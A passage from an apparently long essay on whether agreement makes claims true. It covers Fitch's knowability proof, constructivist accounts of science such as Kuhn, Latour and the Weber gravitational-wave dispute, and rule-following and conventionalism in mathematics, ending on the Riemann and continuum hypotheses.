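3. The whole of line 2 is then a truth, so by line 1 it is knowable: ◇K(p and ¬Kp).
4. Suppose that somebody does know it: K(p and ¬Kp).
5. Anyone who knows the whole knows both halves: Kp and K¬Kp.
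6. People know only truths, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp. Together with Kp from line 5, this is a contradiction.
7. So line 4 is false: ¬K(p and ¬Kp).
8. Line 7 rests on logic and the principles about knowledge alone, so it is necessary.
9. It is therefore impossible to know the whole of line 2: ¬◇K(p and ¬Kp). This contradicts line 3.
10. So if line 1 is true, line 2 is false, and there is no p such that p and ¬Kp.
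11. So for every p, if p, then Kp.

The key step is line 2. Nobody could know both that the number was odd and that nobody ever knows it was odd, because knowing the first claim would make the second false.

Realists reject line 1. They never thought that every truth was knowable, and Timothy Williamson describes the result as an embarrassment for their opponents rather than a paradox. Intuitionists, whose logic ties truth to proof or verification, accept everything up to line 10 but not line 11, because they don't allow the general step from "it is not the case that not p" to "p". They can therefore say that not every truth is known without accepting that there is an unknown truth.

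In intuitionist logic, however, line 10 implies that if nobody ever knows something, it is false. Suppose nobody ever knows whether the number of dinosaurs was odd. Then it was not odd, since nobody ever knows that it was, and it was not *not* odd either, since nobody ever knows that. To avoid this contradiction, intuitionists have to deny that there are questions nobody ever settles, though they can add that not every question has been settled. Dummett embraced these consequences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers find the appeal to intuitionist logic unsatisfying by itself.

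Others keep the proof's logic and amend line 1. Neil Tennant restricts it to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which rules out line 3. Critics object that the restriction's only motive is to escape the proof. Dorothy Edgington requires only that someone in some possible situation could know what is true in the actual one. A merely possible observer could then know that the number was odd in our situation and that nobody in it ever finds out. Williamson asks how such an observer could think about our situation in particular.

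Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof is flawed and, if so, where. The proof does little to weaken the hope that Peirce described in 1893, because someone can hope to answer each question she takes up and still admit that there are some truths no one can know.

### What the defenders kept

Putnam had given up the view by the early 1990s. In lectures he published in 1994, which Wright quotes, he said that if the accusation against Borden is true, what makes it true is "simply that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". Her guilt may be impossible to establish, but Putnam no longer found that mysterious, since nobody ever supposed that we can identify every killer.

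Habermas withdrew the consensus definition in *Truth and Justification* (1999). Albrecht Wellmer had objected that beliefs people could justify only in an idealised discussion are not knowledge that human beings can have, and Habermas accepted this. He then held that truth "transcends justification", so even the best-supported claim may turn out to be false. Galán Vélez describes this as abandoning the consensus theory, although Habermas kept his older account for moral claims. Ueda, in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* (2020), interprets it as a revised consensus theory that relies on agreement in real discussions. But Ueda adds the condition that the agreement must reliably capture the objective world. This gives the facts the role realists always said they had, so on either interpretation, fair agreement alone no longer makes a claim true.

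Misak still defends a version of Peirce's view. In *Truth and the end of inquiry* (Misak, 1991), she separates defining truth from spelling out what follows if a statement is true. She argues that people would agree on a true statement if they pursued inquiry as far as it could fruitfully go. She also accepts the converse, that any statement people would agree on under those conditions is true. In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak, 2026), she argues that a single pragmatist account covers every kind of belief that can be true.

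Misak's thesis is weaker than a definition, but that alone doesn't protect it from Plantinga's proof. Wright notes that the proof works against any claim that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if people would believe it in ideal conditions. Keeping only the claim that people would agree on whatever is true would block the proof. Read as a strict law, however, that claim still faces objections from lost facts and Fitch's argument, because both concern truths that no inquiry would reach. The thesis is safer as a hope that guides inquiry, which is how Misak reads Peirce, but then it doesn't guarantee that people would agree on any particular truth.

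A version of the evidential claim remains, that agreement which has survived serious criticism is evidence of truth. How strong that evidence is depends on how people reached the agreement. A mistake in timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons is unlikely to be repeated in a laboratory measurement, so when both methods give the same speed for light, the match is hard to explain unless both are nearly right. Condorcet's theorem on majority votes also depends on judges who don't all make the same mistakes. The agreement among readers of Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem was weaker evidence, because they all followed the same written argument and missed the same gap.

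Peirce wrote in 1885 that inquirers had already reached the final opinion on innumerable questions, even if a hundredth of what seemed beyond doubt was wrong. He couldn't say which hundredth was wrong, and someone deciding whether to rely on a claim today can't know what inquirers will finally agree on either. But they can find out how many separate ways people have reached the claim and whether anyone capable of refuting it has tried.

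## The view that scientific facts are made by communities

Scientists have to agree on which attempts to refute a claim were serious before they can say that the claim has survived them. An experiment that fails to find a predicted effect counts against a claim only if the experimenter did it properly, and her colleagues decide whether she did. Social constructivists build on this point, arguing that scientists decide together which instruments to trust, which results to dismiss as noise and which objections to ignore, and that nobody can compare the outcome with nature independently of these practices. The boldest version of the view holds that a scientific fact is whatever a community accepts once its members stop arguing.

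History gives the view some support. Albert Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes the historian Peter Galison's account, in which they stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, which matched their theory. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a value that did not match it. A constructivist can point out that Einstein and de Haas ended their experiment when the result fit their expectations, and a realist can point out that later results contradicted those expectations.

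The writers most often cited for constructivism disagree about how far it goes. Some of their claims are about what makes a scientific statement true, but most are about how scientists come to believe it. Readers have often mistaken the claims about belief for claims about truth.

### Kuhn on choosing between theories

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science, held that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a set of model solutions that shows them which problems to tackle and what a good answer looks like. In a scientific revolution, they replace their paradigm with an incompatible one. Supporters of each paradigm judge both by the standards of their own, so neither side can prove its case to the other. Kuhn (1962) wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that in such a choice "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

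The standards scientists use to judge theories can change. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's theory of gravitation was poor because it gave no mechanism for the Sun's pull on a distant planet. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped seeing this as a fault. When Coulomb later proposed a similar law for electric charges, its resemblance to Newton's counted in its favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

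Kuhn's sentence is about how scientists choose theories, not about what makes theories true, though it sounds like the constitutive claim. In a postscript of 1969, Kuhn complained that critics had taken him to mean that scientists choose without good reasons. He thought they had such reasons, including accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that these eventually decided the matter for the group. But two scientists can weigh the reasons differently without either making a mistake. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go back through it until one of them has to admit an error, and Kuhn thought that scientists choosing between theories had no such procedure. He also thought the disagreement was useful because it spread the risk. Science would stall if every scientist embraced each new theory, or if none ever did.

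Kuhn also rejected the idea that successive theories come closer to the truth, because he saw no way to say what is "really there" without relying on some theory. He had no doubt that Einstein's physics solves more puzzles than Newton's and that Newton's solves more than Aristotle's, but he saw no steady direction in what the three say the world is made of. In an interview with Sigurdsson (1990), he said that scientists judge statements true or false within a theoretical system, and that between systems they can only decide which one they would rather have. He also called experiment and observation absolutely crucial in that interview. Kuhn therefore rejected the realists' comparison of theories with what is really there, but he did not replace it with agreement.

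Realists usually reply that people can mean different things by a word and still be talking about the same thing. Newton's followers thought that mass never changes, whereas Einstein held that it can be converted into energy. If both were describing the same quantity, it makes sense to ask who described it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this only a partial defence, because a word can keep referring to the same thing through a scientific revolution but doesn't have to. Realists also have to explain how anyone could know that a later theory is closer to the truth.

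### Latour and Woolgar in the laboratory

In the 1970s the French scholar Bruno Latour spent about two years observing a laboratory in California. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) uses his observations to describe how a statement becomes a fact. Its main example is TRF, a substance from the brain that helps control the thyroid gland. Chemists worked for eight years to find its structure. In January 1968 they still knew that what they were describing might be an artefact of their own procedures, but by January 1970 they regarded the structure as a discovery about nature.

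A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules from the masses of their fragments, did much to end the dispute. Rivals could easily find fault with evidence from thin-layer chromatography, a simpler technique, but to contest the mass spectrometer's result they would have had to contest a large part of physics. Latour and Woolgar concluded that "out-there-ness" is the consequence of scientific work "rather than its cause". Scientists called the structure real only after they had stopped arguing about it, so Latour and Woolgar held that its reality cannot explain why the argument stopped.

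They added that they were not denying that facts or reality exist, and called their argument a methodological precaution. Read this way, the argument is about belief and is good advice for a historian. The chemists of 1968 could not settle their dispute by appealing to the true structure of TRF, because they were still trying to find it. The philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen similarly takes Latour to deny that anyone has independent access to reality, not that reality exists.

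Latour and Woolgar went further in discussing somatostatin, which the laboratory also studied and which blocks the release of growth hormone. A hospital can confirm this effect only by using the same kind of test as the laboratory, and they inferred that somatostatin cannot leave the network of social practice "which makes possible its existence". But the hospital needs the test only to detect the fall in growth hormone, which somatostatin causes. If nobody is available to run the test one afternoon, that is no reason to think that somatostatin has stopped working.

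The argument about timing has a similar gap. The difficulty of contesting the mass spectrometer explains why nobody objected to the spectrum once it appeared, but not why the spectrum had those particular lines. It is hard to see how anyone could explain the lines without mentioning the molecules in the sample. Latour and Woolgar also report that scientists accepted one supposed component of TRF for a few years before finding that it came from their purification process. If ending a dispute made things real, that component would have been real until the scientists changed their minds.

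### Rorty and the approval of one's peers

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". This is his best-known remark about truth, and it seems to state the constitutive claim plainly, but he later called it "incautious and misleading hyperbole", according to Erraticus (2021). An essay on Rorty in Forma de Vida shows that he had already corrected a stronger reading of it in 1980, when he distinguished the claim that nothing makes statements true from the claim that social approval makes them true, and said he held only the first.

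Rorty argued that if inquirers have no test for truth beyond the tests they would use to justify a belief to the best-informed and most critical audience they can imagine, then saying that they also aim at truth makes no difference to what they do. But this does not explain what makes one audience better informed than another. The natural answer is that it is less likely to be wrong, which relies on the idea of truth that Rorty wanted to do without.

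Rorty also distinguished the world from truth, in a passage that New Learning Online's *Richard Rorty on Truth and Language* reproduces. He wrote that the world is out there because human minds did not cause most of what is in it, but that truth is not out there because only sentences are true and people make sentences. A realist can accept this much, because people can make a sentence without deciding whether it is true, just as they can draw a map without deciding where the rivers run.

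By the end of his life, Rorty had conceded nearly everything a realist would ask for. In 2007 he wrote that "eternal and absolute truth is the only kind of truth there is", although people find out what is true only by reaching a consensus that may not last. In a passage quoted in Forma de Vida, he thought only the evidential claim could be rescued from the idea that consensus produces truth, namely that finding out what others believe is usually a good way to decide what to believe oneself.

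### Weber's waves and the experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, used a dispute in physics to make a more specific case for constructivism. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events among the stars. In the 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built detectors out of large aluminium cylinders, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Heat and local disturbances also make a cylinder vibrate, so Weber looked for moments when two cylinders far apart vibrated together. In 1969 he announced that he had found such moments. Six other experiments followed and detected no waves.

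Collins started interviewing the scientists involved in 1972 to find out why repeating the experiment had not settled the matter. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains that running such a detector takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so someone who fails to find the waves may have done the experiment badly. Usually everyone already knows the right answer, so the result shows whether the experimenter was competent. For example, if a student's thermometer reads 60°C in a pan of boiling water at sea level, something is wrong with the thermometer.

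Nobody knew whether the gravitational waves Weber reported were real. To find out, physicists needed a good detector, meaning one that would register the waves if strong enough ones were arriving. But to find out whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether it ought to have registered anything. Weber could consistently say that the waves were there and the six other experiments were poor, while his critics could say that there were no such waves and his experiment was the poor one. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress and argued that the dispute could in principle go on for ever. The regress is a problem for any claim that only a new kind of instrument can test, whether a physicist or an AI system makes it.

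By about 1975 nobody but Weber believed that he had seen the waves, and he never changed his mind before he died in 2000 (Collins 2011). In Collins's view, the negative results were not enough to end the dispute, and some scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic 2017) summarises Collins's conclusion that the circle is broken by an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experimental procedures.

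At first Collins took this to show something about nature. In a 1975 paper, quoted in the course slides *Tacit knowledge*, he looked forward to the community making up its mind, when "a new natural element in the scientific world" would have been constructed. By 1981, Collins writes, he had decided that his studies could not prove this. They could show only that data do not settle a dispute in the short term while some scientists are still willing to argue. He could not say whether, in the long run, nature determines what scientists conclude.

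### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher of science, argues that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his case. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, which their equipment and analysis picked up. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses using Weber's method of analysis.

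Weber could answer that real waves might differ from the test pulses, for example by lasting longer, and that his method suited such waves better. So his critics applied his method to their own data and searched specifically for longer pulses. Neither search found anything. The groups also exchanged data and computer programs, so each could look for mistakes in the others' work. Groups that all rely on the same program will share any error in it, but they avoid this risk if each runs its own program on the others' data.

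Weber's analysis also had faults. He admitted that an error in a computer program had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and would cross the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, so no wave could have caused them. His method presumably found false coincidences in other data too.

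This last fault is the strongest evidence against the regress, the argument that nobody can judge a detector without first knowing whether the waves are there. A physicist can find a programming error or notice that two clocks disagree without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, so these checks are fully independent.

Calibration is easier to resist, because it assumes that a test pulse affects the cylinder much as a gravitational wave would. In notes on a Cardiff University website, Collins maintains that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting calibration. Franklin replies that Weber's case is not typical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he thinks there is no real doubt in most experiments that the test signal is suitable. For example, a physicist can test a new spectrometer by checking that it shows the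 well-known spectral lines of hydrogen.

Collins is right that a determined scientist can reject any single check. But each rejection requires a further assumption, and the assumptions add up. By 1975 Weber's supporters would have had to believe in waves that all the other experiments had missed and that looked nothing like any of the pulses their critics had tried. They would also have had to trust an analysis that had found coincidences between signals recorded four hours apart. Franklin admits that physicists have no formal rule for when to stop believing a claim like this. But they could still have decided on the evidence, as a jury can without a formula for reasonable doubt.

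Collins's account is still partly right. Physicists had to judge how much each fault mattered, and some of them campaigned for their judgement. A historian would have to include this to explain why belief in the waves collapsed when it did. But people can campaign for a conclusion that the evidence supports, as these physicists did.

### What the 2015 detection settled

On 14 September 2015, a different kind of instrument detected a gravitational wave. Its two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, use lasers to compare the lengths of arms four kilometres long and can register a change of one ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. They recorded the same signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. Collins, who had followed the field for over forty years, at first assumed it was another false alarm. By Thursday of that week he had decided it was "the real thing" and started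 writing a book about it.

The detection showed that gravitational waves exist, but it did not vindicate Weber, because his critics had disputed only his claim to have detected them. In the decades after his announcement, physicists made about half a dozen further claims with detectors more sensitive than his, and the community rejected them all. Weber's position was much like that of Kempe, who gave a faulty proof of a true theorem. Even if the waves of 2015 had been as strong as Weber thought, the coincidences four hours apart would still have been a mistake.

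The detection does not refute Collins's later position either, because he no longer says that communities construct the waves. He asks why nobody in mainstream physics doubts this claim when physicists rejected all the earlier ones, and he thinks that a sociologist who answers "because this time it is real" has stopped doing sociology. He adds that physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave detector by whether it finds waves, as they judge a thermometer by putting it in boiling water. The regress has ended because people now know what a working detector should find. A constructivist would say "agree on" instead of "know", and the detection alone does not rule out that description.

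Two rehearsals for the discovery are harder to describe in this way. To give the scientists practice, organisers secretly inserted fake signals, later known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog, into the detectors. Collins watched the scientists debate what they had found and reports that the data did not settle the question, because the analysis depended on assumptions that no calculation could prove. He concluded that reaching a verdict involved social agreement. No doubt it did, but the people who had inserted the signals already knew the right answer, and if everyone else had agreed that Big Dog was noise, they would have been wrong.

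### Whether explaining a belief bears on its truth

Collins's refusal to explain a belief by its truth resembles the symmetry principle of David Bloor, who helped found an influential school in the sociology of science at Edinburgh. Bloor named the school's approach the Strong Programme, and *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* lists the four requirements he set in 1976. Sociologists of science should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true beliefs as well as false ones, use the same types of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and be willing to explain their own beliefs in this way. A historian who attributes Weber's belief to ambition and his critics' belief to the facts breaks the symmetry principle.

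Critics such as Boghossian have accused Bloor's school of treating all beliefs as equally valid. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor rejects the charge. He says the symmetry principle requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and so presupposes a difference between them. He calls himself a relativist, by which he means that no knowledge is absolute. In his view, scientific theories are open to revision, and they get some things approximately right and others wrong. Most realists are fallibilists and could agree with nearly all of this. Bloor also criticises Collins for giving the material world too small a part in his explanations.

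The symmetry principle by itself has no consequences for truth. Suppose two children add the same column of figures and get different totals. A psychologist can explain both answers by the same types of cause, such as how the children learned to add, how tired they were and whether they remembered to carry. The explanation is symmetrical, but at least one of the totals is wrong. Weber and his critics likewise formed their beliefs through their training, equipment, computer programs and trust in colleagues, and one of the programs on Weber's side had an error in it.

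Bloor expected social causes to work alongside other types of cause, such as what happens in a detector, in producing scientists' beliefs. His view therefore leaves room for a belief's truth to help explain why scientists hold it. Even a belief with purely social causes can be true. A traveller may believe that a station is closed only because everyone on the bus says so, and the station may well be closed.

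The causes of a belief affect how much evidence other people's agreement provides. If everyone on the bus would have said that the station was closed whether it was or not, their agreement is no evidence that it was closed. Weber's critics, however, probably would not have reported an absence of strong waves if such waves had been arriving. Their calibration suggests this, since their detectors responded when they fed in a pulse. A reader can't judge whether to trust the critics' verdict from an account that mentions only their careers and alliances, because it omits this evidence. Kuhn had a similar complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1992 he derided the idea that only interests and power decide what scientists accept, though his main target, the Strong Programme, may not have deserved it.

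### Longino on criticism

Helen Longino accepts much of what constructivists say about scientific communities but thinks science can be objective. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, some anthropologists believed that hunting by men had driven human evolution, and they interpreted early stone tools as hunting equipment. Others thought that gathering by women had been more important, and they interpreted similar stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. They could not settle the disagreement from the stones alone. A researcher is unlikely to notice an assumption that all her colleagues share, so she needs critics who do not share it.

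Longino concludes that objectivity is a matter of degree, belongs to communities more than to individuals, and depends on four conditions. Scientists need public places to criticise each other's work, such as journals and conferences. They need some shared standards, so that a critic can show that a claim fails by a measure its defenders accept. They must change their views when they cannot answer criticism. And they must treat each other as equals in intellectual authority, so that no view wins because powerful people hold it. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she qualified the last condition to allow for differences in expertise.

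Physicists came fairly close to meeting these conditions in the Weber case. His critics took up his objection by applying his method to their own data, a test that might have proved him right. Weber's standing as the founder of the field did not protect his claim. He replied to the criticisms, but Nautilus reports that other physicists did not find his replies convincing.

A community can meet Longino's conditions, or Habermas's, and still be wrong, because it may lack the instrument that would expose its mistake. But the conditions help us judge when agreement is good evidence, and an outsider can check whether they are met as well as count the people who agree.

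They are less helpful on when a community may stop listening. Weber went on defending his results for about twenty-five years after other physicists had given up on them. If his colleagues had been obliged to answer him every time, they could never have closed the question, so they had to decide for themselves when they had heard enough. Constructivists will say that this is what they had argued all along. But physicists kept building better detectors after they stopped answering Weber, so they could still have found out if their decision was wrong.

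## Whether agreement makes mathematics true

Physicists kept building detectors after they stopped answering Weber, but mathematicians have no comparable instruments to build. Counting pebbles may confirm that 7 + 5 = 12, but no experiment shows whether there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians defend a theorem with a proof, and defend the proof by appealing to shared axioms and rules of inference. So if agreement makes any claims true besides those about money and capital cities, mathematical claims are likely examples. Any such agreement is more likely to be about rules than about theorems, since Kempe's colleagues agreed on his proof and were wrong.

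### Agreement in language and in opinion

In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein has an imagined critic ask whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This, he adds, is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life".

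Two surveyors who disagree about the length of a field still share a language. Both know what a metre is, lay the rod end to end and count the lengths. In section 242, Wittgenstein says that describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but that people would not call something measuring unless its results were fairly constant. Similarly, if ten people counted the same bag of coins and regularly got ten different totals, they would have no practice of counting, and "there are forty coins in the bag" would mean nothing. Because people usually do get the same total, the sentence has a meaning, and whether it is true depends on the coins.

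Later in the book, Wittgenstein considers the claim that twice two would still be four even if everybody believed it was five. He asks what it would be like for everybody to believe that. He can imagine people with a different calculus, or with a technique that we would not call calculating, and he asks whether they would be wrong. This supports a weaker claim than the constitutive one, although it sounds similar. If a whole people said "twice two is five" but still made tables that stood up on two pairs of legs, the most likely explanation would be that "five" was their word for four. Their agreement would have changed what the sentence meant without changing how many legs the tables had.

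### Kripke's sceptic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical argument from the same book in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. If so, she should answer 5 to be consistent with what she meant before. The sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant plus.

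Her past sums don't show which operation she meant, because they fit both. She may say she learned a rule, to put two heaps together and count the result, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She may say she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to forget to carry, and nobody is disposed to add two numbers too long to read in a lifetime. A disposition also concerns what she *would* answer, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she *should* answer.

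Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. He instead describes when people are entitled to say that she does. A teacher, for example, says that a child has learned to add when the child's answers match the teacher's often enough. A person considered alone could never be said to have got a sum wrong, because her answers could be checked only against what seemed right to her.

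Kripke warned against concluding that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because the community gives it, though many readers conclude this. A theory that defined the sum as whatever nearly everyone would answer would be the theory of dispositions applied to a whole community. It would have some of the same faults, since a whole community can forget to carry and get the sum wrong.

Simon Blackburn objected in 1984 that a community, like an individual, has done only finitely many sums. The sceptic can therefore ask whether the community has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum done so far but differs on others. Crispin Wright had accepted something like this in 1980, when he wrote that a community has no authority above it and therefore no standard to meet. Other critics, among them John McDowell, think that Kripke misread the *Philosophical Investigations*. In section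 201, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding, because people can grasp a rule without interpreting it.

The sceptic's argument also undermines the idea that agreement makes mathematics true. Two people who both write "125" agree about a sum only if they mean the same thing by "68", "plus" and "57". If there are no facts about meaning, there is no fact about whether they agree, only about which marks they wrote. Someone who accepts the argument in full therefore can't use agreement to explain why the answer is 125.

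### Truth by convention

The shared practice Wittgenstein described is mostly unspoken. The logical positivists, philosophers associated with Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that logic and mathematics are true because of something more explicit, the conventions people have adopted for using words. Nobody needs to investigate bachelors to learn that they are unmarried, and the positivists hoped to explain arithmetic in much the same way.

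W. V. Quine replied in *Truth by Convention* (1936). There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't adopt them one by one. They have to adopt general conventions and derive particular truths from them, and Quine saw that the derivation needs logic. For example:

1. By convention, whenever "if p then q" is true and p is true, q is true.
2. "If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" is true, and so is "12 is divisible by 4".
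3. So "12 is even" is true.

To get to the third line, someone has to reason that if the conditions in the convention hold, then the conclusion is true; that the conditions do hold here; and that the conclusion is therefore true. But the convention was supposed to make this pattern of inference valid. Adding another convention to permit the step doesn't help, because someone has to apply that one too. Quine wrote that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions", and credited the idea to Lewis Carroll, who had told it in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise.

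A conventionalist can reply that people follow conventions before they state them, as children speak grammatically without having heard of grammar. Quine found this plausible as a description of behaviour but doubted that it explained anything, because calling an unstated, undeliberate habit a "convention" might only label the fact that people reason logically. Some philosophers think he gave up too soon. Jared Warren, in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), argues that following a rule of inference doesn't involve first accepting a sentence about it, so the regress never starts. If he is right, conventions could explain why a rule is valid for its users. But the users would still have to apply the rule correctly in each case, and Kempe's readers shared the right rules without noticing that his argument broke them.

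### Benacerraf's problem and the constructivists' answer

Given these difficulties, it may seem odd that anyone wants agreement to do this work. The motive comes largely from a 1973 paper by the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf, *Mathematical Truth*. Benacerraf compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

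"Mathematical Truth", a 1973 paper by Paul Benacerraf, compares the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 does (1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14). The sentences have the same grammar, so the second should be true for the same sort of reason as the first, which is that three things of the right kind exist. People can learn about old cities by visiting them or reading documents from them. But if numbers exist outside space and time, they affect nobody, and it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. Accounts that make numbers easy to know about, for instance by equating truth with provability, tend to give the second sentence a different sort of meaning from the first. Hartry Field later stated the difficulty without relying on any theory of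 knowledge. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are supposedly nearly all true, and anyone who believes in abstract numbers needs to explain this by something other than luck.

Social constructivists answer that people made numbers. Reuben Hersh, an American mathematician, argued in *What Is Mathematics, Really?* (1997) that numbers belong with laws and money, which are neither physical objects nor private thoughts. Paul Ernest's *Social Constructivism as a Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998) comes closer to the constitutive claim by explaining the objectivity of mathematics as social acceptance, which mathematicians reach by proposing and criticising proofs. Julian Cole, in papers from 2009 onwards, treats mathematical objects as parts of an institution. One objection is that institutions begin on some date and could have been different, while numbers seem timeless and necessary. Cole replies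 that people give mathematical objects these features in order to use them to describe things at any time and in any circumstances.

Constructivism makes some mathematical knowledge easier to explain. People know that a bishop moves diagonally because they maintain the rules of chess, and on this view they know the axioms of arithmetic in the same way. But nobody decided that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. Players had to discover this, and they would still have failed to force mate if they had all agreed it was possible. Hersh accepted the same point about mathematics in 1979, when he wrote that mathematical objects, once people have created them, have definite properties whether or not anyone knows about them.

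Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for *Scientific American*, objected that when two dinosaurs met two others in a clearing, there were four dinosaurs there, even though no humans were around to agree on it. Hersh could accept this. He distinguished "four" as an adjective, which describes the dinosaurs, from "four" as a noun, which names something in human culture. The distinction seems reasonable, but it means that agreement doesn't make sums about dinosaurs correct.

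### What mathematicians choose

Mathematicians choose their definitions, but not what follows from them. Many once counted 1 as a prime number. Later mathematicians stopped doing so, mainly because it is convenient for every whole number above 1 to have exactly one factorisation into primes. Under either definition, 91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91.

Mathematicians also choose their axioms. Granville contrasts Frege, who thought axioms had to be true, with the German mathematician David Hilbert, who thought no set of axioms was the right one. Hilbert wanted axioms that were consistent and let a subject develop. Most mathematicians now work within ZFC, a standard list of axioms for set theory, but Granville notes that they readily accept other systems if there are good reasons for them.

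Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs that mathematicians were already giving. On their account, that is why a good proof can usually be turned into a formal one. They criticise what philosophers call the standard view, on which an informal proof is correct only if someone could, with enough work, write it out as a formal derivation. Jody Azzouni, who defends a version of that view, argues that mathematicians agree so often because their proofs indicate that a derivation exists.

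A constructivist would be partly right to argue from Weatherall and Wolfson's history that people made the standard as well as the results. But logicians who fit a system to existing practice still have to find out what the system proves. Frege designed his system carefully and didn't know that it proved a contradiction.

Mathematicians choose axioms, but the truth about whole numbers can't be only what follows from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms of the usual kind is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. Granville's example is a theorem of Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington about arranging finite sets. Mathematicians can't prove it from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but they can prove it from stronger ones. If truth meant following from the standard axioms, this theorem wouldn't be true, even though each single case of it can be checked by a finite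 calculation.

### A calculation that anyone can do

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far choice reaches. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line. The position of the zeros governs how evenly the primes are spread. In 2002 the American mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about ordinary whole numbers:

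σ(n) ≤ H_n + exp(H_n) · log(H_n) for every n ≥ 1.

Here σ(n), or sigma of n, is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, including 1 and n. The harmonic number H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The expression exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718, and log is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so σ(12) = 28. Adding 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/12 gives H_12 ≈ 3.1032. Then exp(3.1032) ≈ 22.269 and log(3.1032) ≈ 1.1324, and their product is about 25.219. Adding 3.1032 gives about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly. The gap is much wider for the prime 13 because σ(13) is only 14 and the right-hand side is about 31.0.

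If the inequality had failed for even one n, the Riemann hypothesis would have been false. Most number theorists believed the hypothesis before Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of the AI system Claude, but their belief had no effect on the divisors of any number. Anyone who suspected a particular n could have checked it independently by adding up its divisors and comparing the sum with the right-hand side, though no number of successful checks could have proved the hypothesis.

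The calculation relies on agreed meanings for "divides" and "plus", as a conventionalist will say. But suppose some enormous n had failed and mathematicians had agreed to keep the hypothesis anyway. They would have had to leave out one of n's divisors, or add up the fractions differently for that n alone. They could define a new function this way and even call it sigma, but the hypothesis about the old function would still be false.

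The inequality also means that if mathematicians showed that the Riemann hypothesis could be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms, they would have shown that it is true. If the inequality failed for some n, plain arithmetic would refute the hypothesis, so if no refutation exists, the inequality holds for every n.

### The continuum hypothesis

No such argument works for the continuum hypothesis, which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878. In Cantor's sense, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. He showed that there are more real numbers, the numbers that finite or infinite decimals can express, than whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. His hypothesis was that no collection has a size between those two. According to Granville, Gödel showed in 1940 that mathematicians can't refute the hypothesis from the standard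 axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. Adding either the hypothesis or its denial to the axioms gives a consistent system, provided the axioms themselves are consistent.

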